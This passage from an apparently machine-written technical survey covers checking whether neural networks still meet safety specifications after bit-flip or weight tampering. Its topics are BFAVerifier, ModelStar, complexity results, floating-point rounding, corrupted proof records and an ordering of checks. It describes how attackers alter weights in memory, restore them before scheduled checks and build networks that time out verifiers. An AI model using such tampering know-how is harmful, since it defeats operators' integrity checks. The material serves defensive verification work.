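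For the weight a, the flipped values are −1, 0, 1.25 and 1.5. The value −1 stands alone, and with L = 0 the output bound is 1, so it passes. The others give an interval from 0 to 1.5. Since U(x) = (1 + x)/2 for the first ReLU and (1 − x)/2 for the second, the output is at most

1.5·(1 + x)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.25 + 0.25x,

which reaches 1.5 at x = 1 and is inconclusive. Cutting the interval leaves 0 on one side and 1.25 to 1.5 on the other. The value 0 passes with a bound of 1. The remaining interval fails again, and another cut separates 1.25, which passes, from 1.5, which does not. BFAVerifier then puts a on its list of suspect parameters.

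### An exact answer for the suspect parameters

A suspect parameter may still be safe, because DeepPoly's lines are only approximations. To settle whether it is, BFAVerifier writes the question as a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The optimiser Gurobi then searches for an input and a flip that together violate the specification.

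Each possible flip gets a variable δ that is 1 if the attacker makes that flip and 0 otherwise. For the weight a, the encoding is

a = 1 + 0.25δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ − δ₃ − 2δ₄, with δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ = 1.

Setting δ₂ = 1 gives a = 1.5, and setting δ₄ = 1 gives a = −1. With several suspect parameters, the δ variables for all of them must sum to 1, so the attacker can alter only one parameter.

The network multiplies a by p, the value of ReLU(x), and a product of two unknowns is not linear. But because each δ is 0 or 1 and p lies between 0 and 1, linear constraints can express a product t = δ·p exactly:

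t ≥ 0, t ≤ δ, t ≤ p, t ≥ p + δ − 1.

They force t to be 0 if δ = 0 and to equal p if δ = 1. Similar variables are needed to record whether each ReLU is active. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting program has no solution exactly when the network tolerates every attack in the budget. For the small network, the solver would return δ₂ = 1 and x = 1.

BFAVerifier is sound and complete for networks with ReLUs. For networks with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use only the fast step, which is sound but may not determine whether the specification can be broken.

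### How much faster than enumeration

Zhang and colleagues first compared the fast step with running DeepPoly separately on every attacked network. They used 28 classifiers of handwritten digits, with 4-bit or 8-bit parameters and between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons. Because the largest network had about six million parameters, they tested a random sample from each layer. The attacker could flip up to one, two or four bits of a single parameter.

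On the 4-bit networks, enumeration took about 73 GPU-hours and BFAVerifier took 14. On the 8-bit networks, enumeration took 488 GPU-hours and BFAVerifier took 15, so BFAVerifier was more than 30 times as fast. The gap widens with more bits because enumeration has more bit-flip patterns to check. With up to four flips, a 4-bit parameter can take 15 new values and an 8-bit parameter can take 162, but BFAVerifier starts with two intervals in both cases.

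BFAVerifier's speed did not make it less precise. It cleared every parameter that enumeration cleared, between 95 and 99 per cent of the sample depending on the setting, and occasionally a few more. Without repeatedly cutting intervals, it would have cleared fewer parameters, by up to 0.59 per cent of all those tested.

### How many networks are tolerant

An attacker needs only one vulnerable parameter, so proving 99 per cent of them safe does not make a network tolerant. The ACAS Xu results show how much this matters. DeepPoly could prove few specifications for the original ACAS Xu networks, so Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions with 8-bit parameters. They selected 55 network-specification pairs in which the specification held before any bits were flipped, and tested each pair allowing up to one, two or four bit flips in a single parameter.

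| Situation and required advisory | Problems | Tolerance proved | Breaking flip found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead: weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead: weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead: strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Intruder ahead: strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

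BFAVerifier settled 147 of the 165 problems within the one-hour limit for each. It proved tolerance in only 14 and found an attack that breaks the specification in the other 133. For the weak-left and strong-right advisories with an intruder ahead, it found an attack in every case, even when the attacker could flip only one bit. Yet the fast step had cleared 98.0 to 99.9 per cent of the parameters in each group.

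These specifications require the network to give one particular advisory, which makes them stricter than the one by Katz and colleagues in the first section, which only forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. A flip that changes "strong right" to "weak right" counts as a violation, so the results do not measure how often a single flip could produce the most dangerous answer.

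Zhang and colleagues checked whether any single bit flip in six small digit classifiers with 8-bit parameters could change the labels of 20 images, with the images themselves held fixed. The results varied from network to network.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Images whose label survives every single flip |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 0 of 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 11 of 20 |
| 3 × 50 | 20 of 20 |
| 5 × 10 | 0 of 20 |
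| 5 × 30 | 20 of 20 |
| 5 × 50 | 0 of 20 |

Zhang and colleagues observe that larger networks appear to tolerate flips better. In the last row, however, the 5 × 50 network failed on all 20 images, while the smaller 5 × 30 network passed on all 20.

A further test of BFAVerifier covered every parameter of networks with 100 neurons per layer and also allowed small changes to the image. With three hidden layers, BFAVerifier proved tolerance in 316 of 360 problems, found a flip that broke the specification in 10, and timed out on 34. With five hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters, it proved tolerance in 296, found a breaking flip in 10, and timed out on 54. Larger image changes made the problems much harder. With 4-bit parameters and no change to the image, it proved tolerance in all 120 problems using bounds alone. With the largest image changes and up to four flips, it proved tolerance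 in 22 of 40 problems and timed out on 16.

A failed proof can still be useful, because BFAVerifier lists the parameters it could not prove safe. The list contains every parameter that could break the specification, along with some false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest using existing integrity mechanisms to protect only these parameters, which might be as few as 0.01 per cent of the network. If the protection holds, an attacker who can alter one parameter can alter only those that the fast step has already proved safe. The listed parameters were more common in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks but clustered in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers, so no fixed choice of layers to protect would work for both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list is equally useful to an attacker.

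These guarantees assume that only one parameter changes, which is their main weakness. The attacks on language models described in the second section often flipped bits in several weights, and the flip rates on GPUs reported in 2026 make larger attacks more plausible. SymPoly's formulas can handle several uncertain weights at once, but a network with 130,000 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs. Grouping the pairs so that one calculation covers many of them is an open problem.

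BFAVerifier also requires weights to be stored as integers. In a floating-point network, a flipped exponent bit can make the interval so wide that the bounds are useless. Zhang and colleagues consider such networks so vulnerable that it makes more sense to demonstrate attacks on them than to try to prove that they tolerate bit flips.

### Small shifts in many weights

Some changes affect every weight slightly instead of one weight drastically. Quantisation and the continuous attacks described in the second section do this. Analog chips do too, because they represent weights by physical quantities such as electrical conductance and never reproduce them exactly. The natural budget for such changes is a range for each weight, such as its original value plus or minus ε.

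If each of the four weights in the small network can shift by up to ε while the biases stay at zero, an attacker gets the largest output, (1 + ε)² at x = 1, by raising both the first hidden weight and a. Doing the same on the other side gives the same value at x = −1. The specification holds as long as (1 + ε)² < 1.5, which means ε must be below about 0.22. If only the output weights can shift, the limit is 0.5, the same as the IVAN theorem gave for the two-leaf tree. That theorem is also a tolerance guarantee, but only for the last layer.

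Researchers have derived such limits for larger networks since about 2020. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier approaches. Weng and colleagues (2020) calculated a range within which the weights could shift without changing a classifier's correct answer, using linear bounds first developed for changes to the input. They also used these limits to choose quantised weights, which gave better accuracy than quantising without them. Tsai and colleagues (2021) started with a given size of shift and bounded how far one class's lead over another could shrink. They later allowed the input and the weights to vary together, and designed training objectives that make networks more tolerant of such changes.

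Wicker and colleagues (2020) developed a related method for Bayesian networks, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The method searches for separate boxes in which all weight values satisfy the specification, then uses them to bound the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe. Zhang and colleagues argue that its treatment of uncertain weights resembles the cruder multiplication method described above and is less precise than SymPoly.

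ModelStar carries more detailed information from layer to layer than the earlier bounds. It represents the possible values at each layer as a *star set*, which consists of all points of the form

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k,

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's are numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Earlier verifiers used star sets to represent a range of inputs. Zubair and colleagues add directions that represent changes in the weights.

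Take the small network at the fixed input x = 0.6, and let a = 1 + α with α between −ε and ε. The hidden values are 0.6 and 0, so the output is

0.6 + 0.6α.

This is a star set with centre 0.6 and one direction, also 0.6, and it describes the possible outputs exactly. If the first hidden weight also varies, as 1 + β, the output becomes

0.6·(1 + α)(1 + β) = 0.6 + 0.6α + 0.6β + 0.6αβ.

The product αβ doesn't fit the form of a star set, so the verifier has to enclose it in a slightly larger set. The same problem arises across the layers of a large network. Zubair and colleagues show that their representation is exact when only one layer's weights vary and an over-approximation when several do. For speed, they also over-approximate the ReLUs that follow.

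ModelStar can assign a separate range to any chosen group of weights in a layer, while the earlier methods set one limit for a whole row or layer. It also handles convolutional layers. Zubair and colleagues report that, on image classifiers, it gives tighter limits than the earlier methods and verifies up to 60 per cent more images. This kind of guarantee covers continuous attacks and BFAVerifier's covers sparse attacks on a single parameter, so neither can replace the other.

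### When unknown weights multiply unknown values

The product αβ affects every method that aims at exact answers. Wurm proved that it is complete for the *existential theory of the reals* (∃ℝ) to decide whether some weights within given ranges, together with some input in X, lead to an unsafe output. This class contains the problems that amount to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and complexity theorists generally expect it to be larger.

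The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, in which each node outputs its weighted sum. Such a network is a single affine function when its weights are fixed, so it is easy to verify. But if the weights are unknown, each layer multiplies them by values that depend on the unknown weights of earlier layers, and the output becomes a polynomial. The problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the ranges narrow as the network grows, with widths proportional to any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of parameters.

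The proof encodes the equation uv = 1 in a network. The input is fixed at 1, so a node connected to it by a weight u has the value u, and a second node has the value v in the same way. Another weight, q, is used in two places, once to multiply the input and once to multiply u, which gives nodes with values q and qu. If an output counts as unsafe only when q = v and qu = 1, then an unsafe output requires uv = 1. Sums such as u + u = v need only a linear condition on the output. Deciding whether a system of sums and products of this form has a solution, with variables between ½ and 2, is already ∃ℝ-complete.

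Combining the equations uv = 1 and u + u = v gives 2u² = 1, so u = 1/√2 and v = √2. A network built from these equations has exactly one unsafe setting of its weights, and that setting includes irrational values, so a certificate for the violation cannot list the weights as fractions or finite decimals.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, classify their tolerance problem as NP-complete. The two results are compatible because there are only finitely many ways to flip the bits. One can certify that a network is not tolerant by listing the flipped bits and one input, then running the altered network on that input. For the small network, the certificate is "second-lowest bit of a, x = 1". Because the certificate shows a violation, the NP-complete question is whether a breaking attack exists, and proving tolerance is the complementary problem. BFAVerifier's exact step also relies on having finitely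 many choices. Its δ variables can turn products into linear constraints only because each is either 0 or 1.

The same argument applies to any budget on a digitally stored network, even one that allows every weight to change, because a certificate listing all the new weights is only about as long as the file. Tolerance requires every change within the budget to be safe on every input, so its definition has two "for every" clauses in a row. A finite budget therefore does not add the alternation between "there is" and "for every" that makes the trigger problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

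Continuous ranges still matter for analog hardware, and a proof over a range also covers every stored value inside it. Wurm concludes that no general polynomial-size encoding can turn the continuous problem into a mixed-integer linear program unless ∃ℝ equals NP. Exact verifiers for fixed weights therefore cannot handle ranges just by adding the weights as extra variables. Methods such as SymPoly and ModelStar avoid this difficulty by over-approximating, which makes them incomplete.

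Wurm's proof depends on using the weight q in two places. Convolutional layers reuse weights like this, but ordinary fully connected layers do not. The theorem therefore does not apply to the small network, which shares no weights. The complexity of the problem is still open when no weights are shared, and also when only a single weight varies over a continuous range.

### Random noise does not make verification easy

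Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that for some hard-to-verify networks, small random changes to the weights do not usually make verification easy. The difficulty of verifying these networks therefore cannot be due to delicate coincidences among the weights, because such changes would destroy them.

Soltanalian considers an adversary who chooses a network, after which random noise shifts every weight and bias independently. The verifier must give the right answer for the noisy network, and its running time is averaged over the noise. He proves that no sound and complete verifier has an average running time that grows only polynomially for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, which few complexity theorists believe. This holds even for networks with one hidden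 layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005.

The proof again encodes 3-SAT, using four ReLUs for each of the m clauses. The largest output of the network is

(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Even if a puzzle is guaranteed either to be solvable or to leave at least a tenth of its clauses unsatisfied, telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. Soltanalian sets the limit halfway between them, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

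The effect of the noise also grows with m, because a larger network has more weights to disturb. But at this noise level the effect grows more slowly than the margin, and the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks could therefore solve the original puzzles. The theorem concerns networks built to be hard to verify, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks behave this way.

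To limit the effect of the noise, he derives a bound that also works as a simple tolerance certificate. A parameter's influence is the most the output can move per unit of change in that parameter. The specification still holds if the changes, each multiplied by its parameter's influence, add up to less than the margin. In the small network, as long as no output weight exceeds 2 in size, the hidden weights and biases have an influence of at most 2, and the output weights and bias have an influence of 1. If all four weights shift by ε, the total is 2·2ε + 2·ε = 6ε. This is below the margin of 0.5 for any ε under about 0.083, a little over a third of the true limit of 0.22.

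## When a passed check does not cover the network that runs

When a verifier returns UNSAT for a modified network, it has proved something about the numbers it read. To draw a conclusion about the machine in service, the operator needs four assumptions:

1. The weights that the verifier read are the weights now running.
2. The machine's arithmetic agrees with the mathematics of the proof.
3. The verifier made no mistake.
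4. Nobody corrupted the record of the original proof that the verifier reused.

If any of the check's assumptions is false, a tampered network can pass. The operator also gets no answer unless the check finishes, which requires a small enough network.

### The weights in memory

Operators usually verify the network's file, but the machine runs a copy in memory. A Rowhammer attack changes that copy but not the file, so a new hash of the file still matches. To check the running network, the operator has to read the weights back from the memory the processor uses and hash or verify those.

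The attacker may also control the software that reads the weights back for checking. Someone with write access to all of a graphics card's memory, as in the GPUBreach experiments, could restore the original weights before each scheduled check and put the altered ones back afterwards. A protected component that reads the memory at random times is harder to evade. If the altered weights are in place a tenth of the time, 44 independent checks have a 99 per cent chance of catching them, according to the formula for TamperNN's markers.

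Even an accurate reading describes the weights only at the moment they are read. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. If a check starts every T seconds and takes c seconds, a lasting change can go unnoticed for up to about T + c seconds. For an ACAS Xu network, c is negligible because the 13,305 parameters take up only about 53 kilobytes in 32-bit storage. A language model with 14 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 28 gigabytes, so c is 14 seconds on a machine that hashes 2 gigabytes per second.

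How small T should be depends on how quickly a wrong output can do harm. In the ACAS Xu specification with the intruder straight ahead, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and close at a speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in under a second. A check every minute limits how long the aircraft flies with altered weights, but it cannot help in that encounter.

Tamper tolerance can preserve a guarantee in some cases where the running weights differ from the checked ones. Suppose random faults flip r bits per hour in the memory that holds the weights, and the operator restores the original weights every T hours. For small rT, two or more flips occur in the same interval between restorations about r²T/2 times per hour. With one flip per hour, this happens about once in five days if the weights are restored every minute, and about once in 300 days if they are restored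 every second. The rest of the time, the guarantee holds for a network that tolerates any one flip. The estimate does not apply to an attacker who can flip two bits in quick succession.

*TAO* (2025) checks the computation instead of the weights. It accepts an operation's result if it lies within a tolerance based on rounding bounds and measured errors. When two parties disagree about a run, the protocol narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. Unlike a check of the weights, this should also expose the altered program code described in the second section, if that code gives wrong results. A change whose effects stay within the tolerance would still pass.

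### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation, so the order of summation can determine whether the same weights meet the specification. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the output neuron of the small network has to add 1.49, 0.004 and 0.004. The exact sum is 1.498, which is below the limit of 1.5. Adding from left to right gives 1.49, because the machine rounds 1.494 down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.498, which rounds to 1.50 and violates the specification.

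Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so the errors are much smaller, but they follow the same pattern. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the sigmoid. In exact arithmetic this function never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. The paper also notes that fast methods for computing convolutions change the order of operations, and that the usual file formats for networks do not record such details. A verifier that reads only the file therefore cannot determine exactly what the machine will compute.

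*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that floating-point error matters in practice by finding inputs that two verifiers had wrongly declared safe. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity extended the argument to deployment. They found that a network's behaviour can depend on the summation order or the precision of the machine that runs it, as Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. A verifier may therefore correctly bound the output in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the running network.

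One could object that rounding errors are far too small to matter. An error of about 10⁻⁷ cannot overcome the small network's margin of 0.5. Murray tested this objection on three ordinary image classifiers by looking for false certificates, cases in which a certifier declares an input robust although the running network gives a nearby input another label. He found them only at robustness radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any change of interest. His search of the test images found none at the usual radii.

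That reassurance holds for networks that were not designed to defeat it. Networks can be built to exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic, so that they pass verification but misbehave when they run. After tampering, an operator has to bound the rounding errors instead of assuming they are small.

Murray's certifier does this for 32-bit arithmetic. Suppose the winning class leads another class by m at the input x, and moving the input by a distance d can shrink that lead by at most L·d. In exact arithmetic, the winner keeps its lead within a radius ε if m > L·ε. His check instead requires

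m > L·ε + E,

where E bounds the total effect of rounding on the lead, both at x and at every input within ε of it. It also tests that no number grows too large for the format.

The value of E rests on a standard result of numerical analysis. Each rounding changes a result by a relative error of at most u, which is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. If a neuron adds n products w_i·v_i, the rounded sum differs from the exact one by at most

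(n·u/(1 − n·u)) · (|w₁v₁| + … + |w_n v_n|),

leaving aside numbers too close to zero for the relative error to apply. The bound holds for every order of summation, so the verifier does not need to know which one the machine uses. For a layer with 3,072 inputs, n·u is about 0.00018. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹ and n·u is 1.5, and the formula gives no bound at all.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify as robust. For the last column, he also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment to measure part of the rounding effect instead of assuming the worst case for all of it.

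| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Items of clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Photographs of objects | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle collisions | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss is modest except on photographs. The certifier also rejected every false certificate in Murray's collection, and it certified no inputs at the usual radii for the networks built to exploit rounding. However, it could not certify any input for any network in 16-bit arithmetic, and many language models use 16-bit weights. It also does not cover programs that merge several operations into one, or arithmetic specific to one kind of chip.

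Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such programs with known answers, the largest containing a network of 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

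Exact reasoning about rounded arithmetic is also hard in theory. Floating-point addition first aligns the two numbers, so a digit of the sum can depend on distant digits of the inputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives an upper limit on the memory needed for verification when the number of exponent bits is fixed, but leaves the general case open. *TorchLean* (2026) describes 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit inside a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It proves that this description agrees with the simpler model of "compute exactly, then round", except when overflow or invalid values occur. A flipped exponent bit can cause both, so a check that relies on the simpler model has to rule them out before it accepts a tampered network.

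For most rechecks, a rounding allowance is enough. If rounding moves the small network's output by at most E, the operator proves that the exact output stays below 1.5 − E. With a = 1.2, the allowance doesn't change the result, because a margin of 0.3 remains. It matters for modified networks whose output comes very close to the limit.

A counterexample near the limit raises the same difficulty. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues reran each reported input in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the input still received full points, but the result did not count as evidence against tools that had answered UNSAT. An operator can rerun the input on the deployed machine and has good reason to treat a near miss as a violation.

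### Mistakes in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and most of the tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or omitted a counterexample. In the competition's scoring, a correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that answers everything still ends with a positive score if fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong. That error rate would be far too high for an aircraft. The runner-up, Vibecheck, raises a newer concern because its developers say, in a description printed by Ladner and colleagues, that they created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It performed very well, but an operator would want evidence for each verdict that does not depend on trusting such a program.

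A second verifier can catch a fault in the first only if it does not share that fault. SuperSimple, for instance, computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so an error in that library could make both give wrong results.

A better safeguard is a proof-producing verifier, whose UNSAT answers a separate program can check. On the small network's branch x ≥ 0, the proof is the contradiction from the Reluplex example, where the sum of the two ReLU values cannot reach 1.5. In a larger network, the verifier derives this kind of contradiction by multiplying many equations by numbers and adding the results. It has to search for these multipliers, which form the *certificate*, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that rounding cannot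 affect the check. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the equations and the length of the fractions.

An operator can also test whether old certificates still hold for new weights, much as DeepInc retries its old equations. The checker must recompute the bounds on the variables too, since they may depend on weights that have changed.

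*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier whose UNSAT proofs use a standard format that an existing independent checker can read. The checker accepted more than 99 per cent of the proofs. PICID gave one wrong answer, and its proof showed which steps might have caused it. The proofs do not cover the preprocessing that translates and simplifies the network, so a mistake there could still go unnoticed.

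The checker can contain mistakes too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says the approach is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is itself open to rounding errors. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for network proofs, and it handles only small networks because it does not support common optimisations. Proofs can also become very long, because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

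For a narrower task, researchers have verified the whole program. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found two bugs and a rounding problem in an earlier robustness certifier. In one demonstration, it reported that a digit classifier was accurate and robust on 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images. For 8,682 of the images it had called robust, the researchers found nearby images that the classifier labelled differently. Their replacement calculates with exact fractions, and they proved that its code meets a precise definition of robustness. However, that definition assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray later found the false certificates described above for this certifier.

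### A corrupted record

An incremental verifier adds another input that an attacker might edit, the stored search tree. Corruption of the tree can cost only time if two conditions hold:

- every input in X belongs to at least one leaf, and
- for every leaf, the verifier proves with the new weights that the leaf contains no counterexample.

If the leaves cover every input and the verifier has just proved each leaf safe, the specification holds. This argument doesn't rely on stored verdicts, bounds or margins, so it holds even if they are false. A program can check coverage by confirming that every ReLU split has both sides or, for input splits, that the boxes leave no gap.

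Suppose an attacker sets a = 1.6 in the small network and also edits the record. The network then violates the specification, for example at x = 1.

| Change to the record | What the verifier does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stored margin of a leaf changed | tries the leaves in another order | violation found |
| 1,000 pointless splits added | computes many more bounds | violation found, perhaps late |
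| Leaf x ≥ 0 deleted | examines only x ≤ 0, where the bound is 1 | false UNSAT |
| Right-hand box cut to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.9 | computes a bound of 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 | false UNSAT |
| Nothing, but the verifier trusts the old bound of 1 | skips the calculation for x ≥ 0 | false UNSAT |
| Limit in the stored specification raised to 2 | proves the wrong specification | UNSAT for outputs below 2 |

A coverage check catches a deleted leaf or a shortened box, and recomputing every bound means the verifier doesn't rely on the old ones. Neither helps against an altered specification, so the operator has to protect the specification file as carefully as the network.

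*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proof trees with the same structure. A checker that tests their splits and leaf proofs against the modified network can accept a tree from an untrusted source. The same is true of Cheng and Yan's stored sets, provided that the verifier recomputes all their conditions, because any sets that meet the conditions prove the specification.

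The verifier does have to trust other records. The margin test compares the rise in output with a stored number m, without re-examining the original network's outputs. An attacker who changes the stored m from 0.5 to 0.7 would make a = 1.6 pass the test, since the output rises by only 0.6. Stored Lipschitz constants, precomputed weight limits and learned conflicts carry the same risk. The method of Elsaleh and colleagues uses learned conflicts to discard cases without new arithmetic, so one forged conflict for each state of the same neuron would rule out every input. The developer should therefore sign these records together with the hash of the original network, or the verifier should recompute them.

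### A check that does not finish

An attacker who cannot corrupt the old proof may still make it useless. Suppose someone adds two identical neurons to the small network, with output weights of 5 and −5:

|x| + 5·ReLU(x + 2) − 5·ReLU(x + 2).

The new terms cancel, so the function does not change. But interval bounds treat the two neurons separately, so on a box of width w they are too high by 5w. The bound on each old leaf rises from 1 to 6, and a verifier that repeatedly halves boxes needs 20 leaves instead of two to prove the specification again. Linear bounds avoid the problem here because both neurons are active for every x in X and the terms cancel exactly. A more elaborate change could defeat linear bounds too. Since a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, someone who can rewrite the file can install a network on which every known complete verifier is likely to run out of time.

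The experiments with DeepInc, IVAN and Olive did not test deliberate tampering, so an operator cannot use the published speed-ups to predict how long a recheck will take after such an attack.

The operator can limit the delay from a useless old search tree by running the incremental recheck and a fresh search side by side, each on half the available computing power. This takes at most about twice as long as the faster of the two would have taken alone, although a network that is hard for both methods will still time out.

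A tamper check has to count a timeout as a failure, although the competition gives it zero points, the same as "unknown". If the operator accepted networks after a timeout, an attacker would only need to make the network hard to verify, which may be easier than hiding a violation from a completed search. Rejecting networks after a timeout lets an attacker force a rejection, but anyone who can change the weights can already do that by damaging the file. The operator can recover from either attack by restoring the original network.

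If the operator has no original network to restore, a partial verification result may still be useful. A verifier that splits the input range into boxes can identify those on which the specification provably holds. A simple program in front of the network can then let through only inputs from those boxes and send the rest to a fallback, such as a human or the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replaced.

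### How large a network verifiers can handle

The studies of incremental verification used small networks. DeepInc's experiments used ACAS Xu, and the image classifiers in the IVAN and Olive experiments had fewer than 10,000 neurons. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 competition include much larger networks, but language models are larger still.

| Network | Weights and biases | Used in |
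|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | DeepInc and IVAN studies, 2026 competition |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 2026 competition |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 2026 competition |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | 2026 competition |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 2026 competition |
| Language models in the SBFA attack | 1.7 to 14 billion | attack experiments only |

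The largest of these language models has about a hundred times as many parameters as VGG16 and about a million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because the size of X and the network's architecture also matter. The 18 specifications for VGG16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer benchmark was deliberately limited to a few layers, and its input values vary by only 1/255 of their range.

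Some methods can handle larger networks because they prove less. Murray cites work from 2026 that extends Lipschitz-based robustness certification to models with a billion parameters. This type of certificate suits rechecking because the Lipschitz constants come directly from the weights, so an operator could recompute them for a modified network without an old search tree. For Murray's own, much smaller networks, computing the constants took between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes, after which each input took milliseconds. The result would cover only robustness around individual inputs, not a safety rule like those for ACAS Xu.

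For a language model with billions of weights, none of the incremental methods described so far is a practical way to re-prove a specification after tampering, but checks of the stored bytes still work.

### An order for the checks

A quick test is worth trying before a slower check if it saves time on average. Suppose the quick test takes t seconds, settles the question with probability p, and otherwise leaves the operator with a check that takes s seconds. Trying it first takes t + (1 − p)·s on average, which is less than s whenever t < p·s. A 5-second test before a 100-second recheck pays off if it succeeds more than 5 per cent of the time. This suggests the following order:

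1. *Hash the weights*, in memory as well as in the file, and compare the result with a signed reference. If they match, the original proof still applies to these weights. If they differ and nobody authorised a change, restore the original at once and carry out the remaining checks on a copy of the altered network.
2. *Run a quick sufficient test*, such as the margin test or containment in stored sets, with an allowance for rounding. A pass settles the specification, provided that any stored numbers the test uses are signed.
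3. *Recheck incrementally*, after confirming that the leaves of the old tree cover X. Recompute every leaf with the new weights, and run any counterexample on the deployed machine.
4. *Verify from scratch* if the recheck stalls or the old tree does not fit the new network. Where the stakes justify it, use a verifier that produces proofs and an independent checker.
5. *Roll back* to the original after a confirmed counterexample, a timeout or an "unknown".

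During a planned update, the original network can stay in service until the new one has passed, so rolling back just means keeping the original. For the small network, a = 1.2 needs only the quick test, while a = b = 1.4 and a = 1.6 also need the incremental recheck, which accepts the first and rejects the second.
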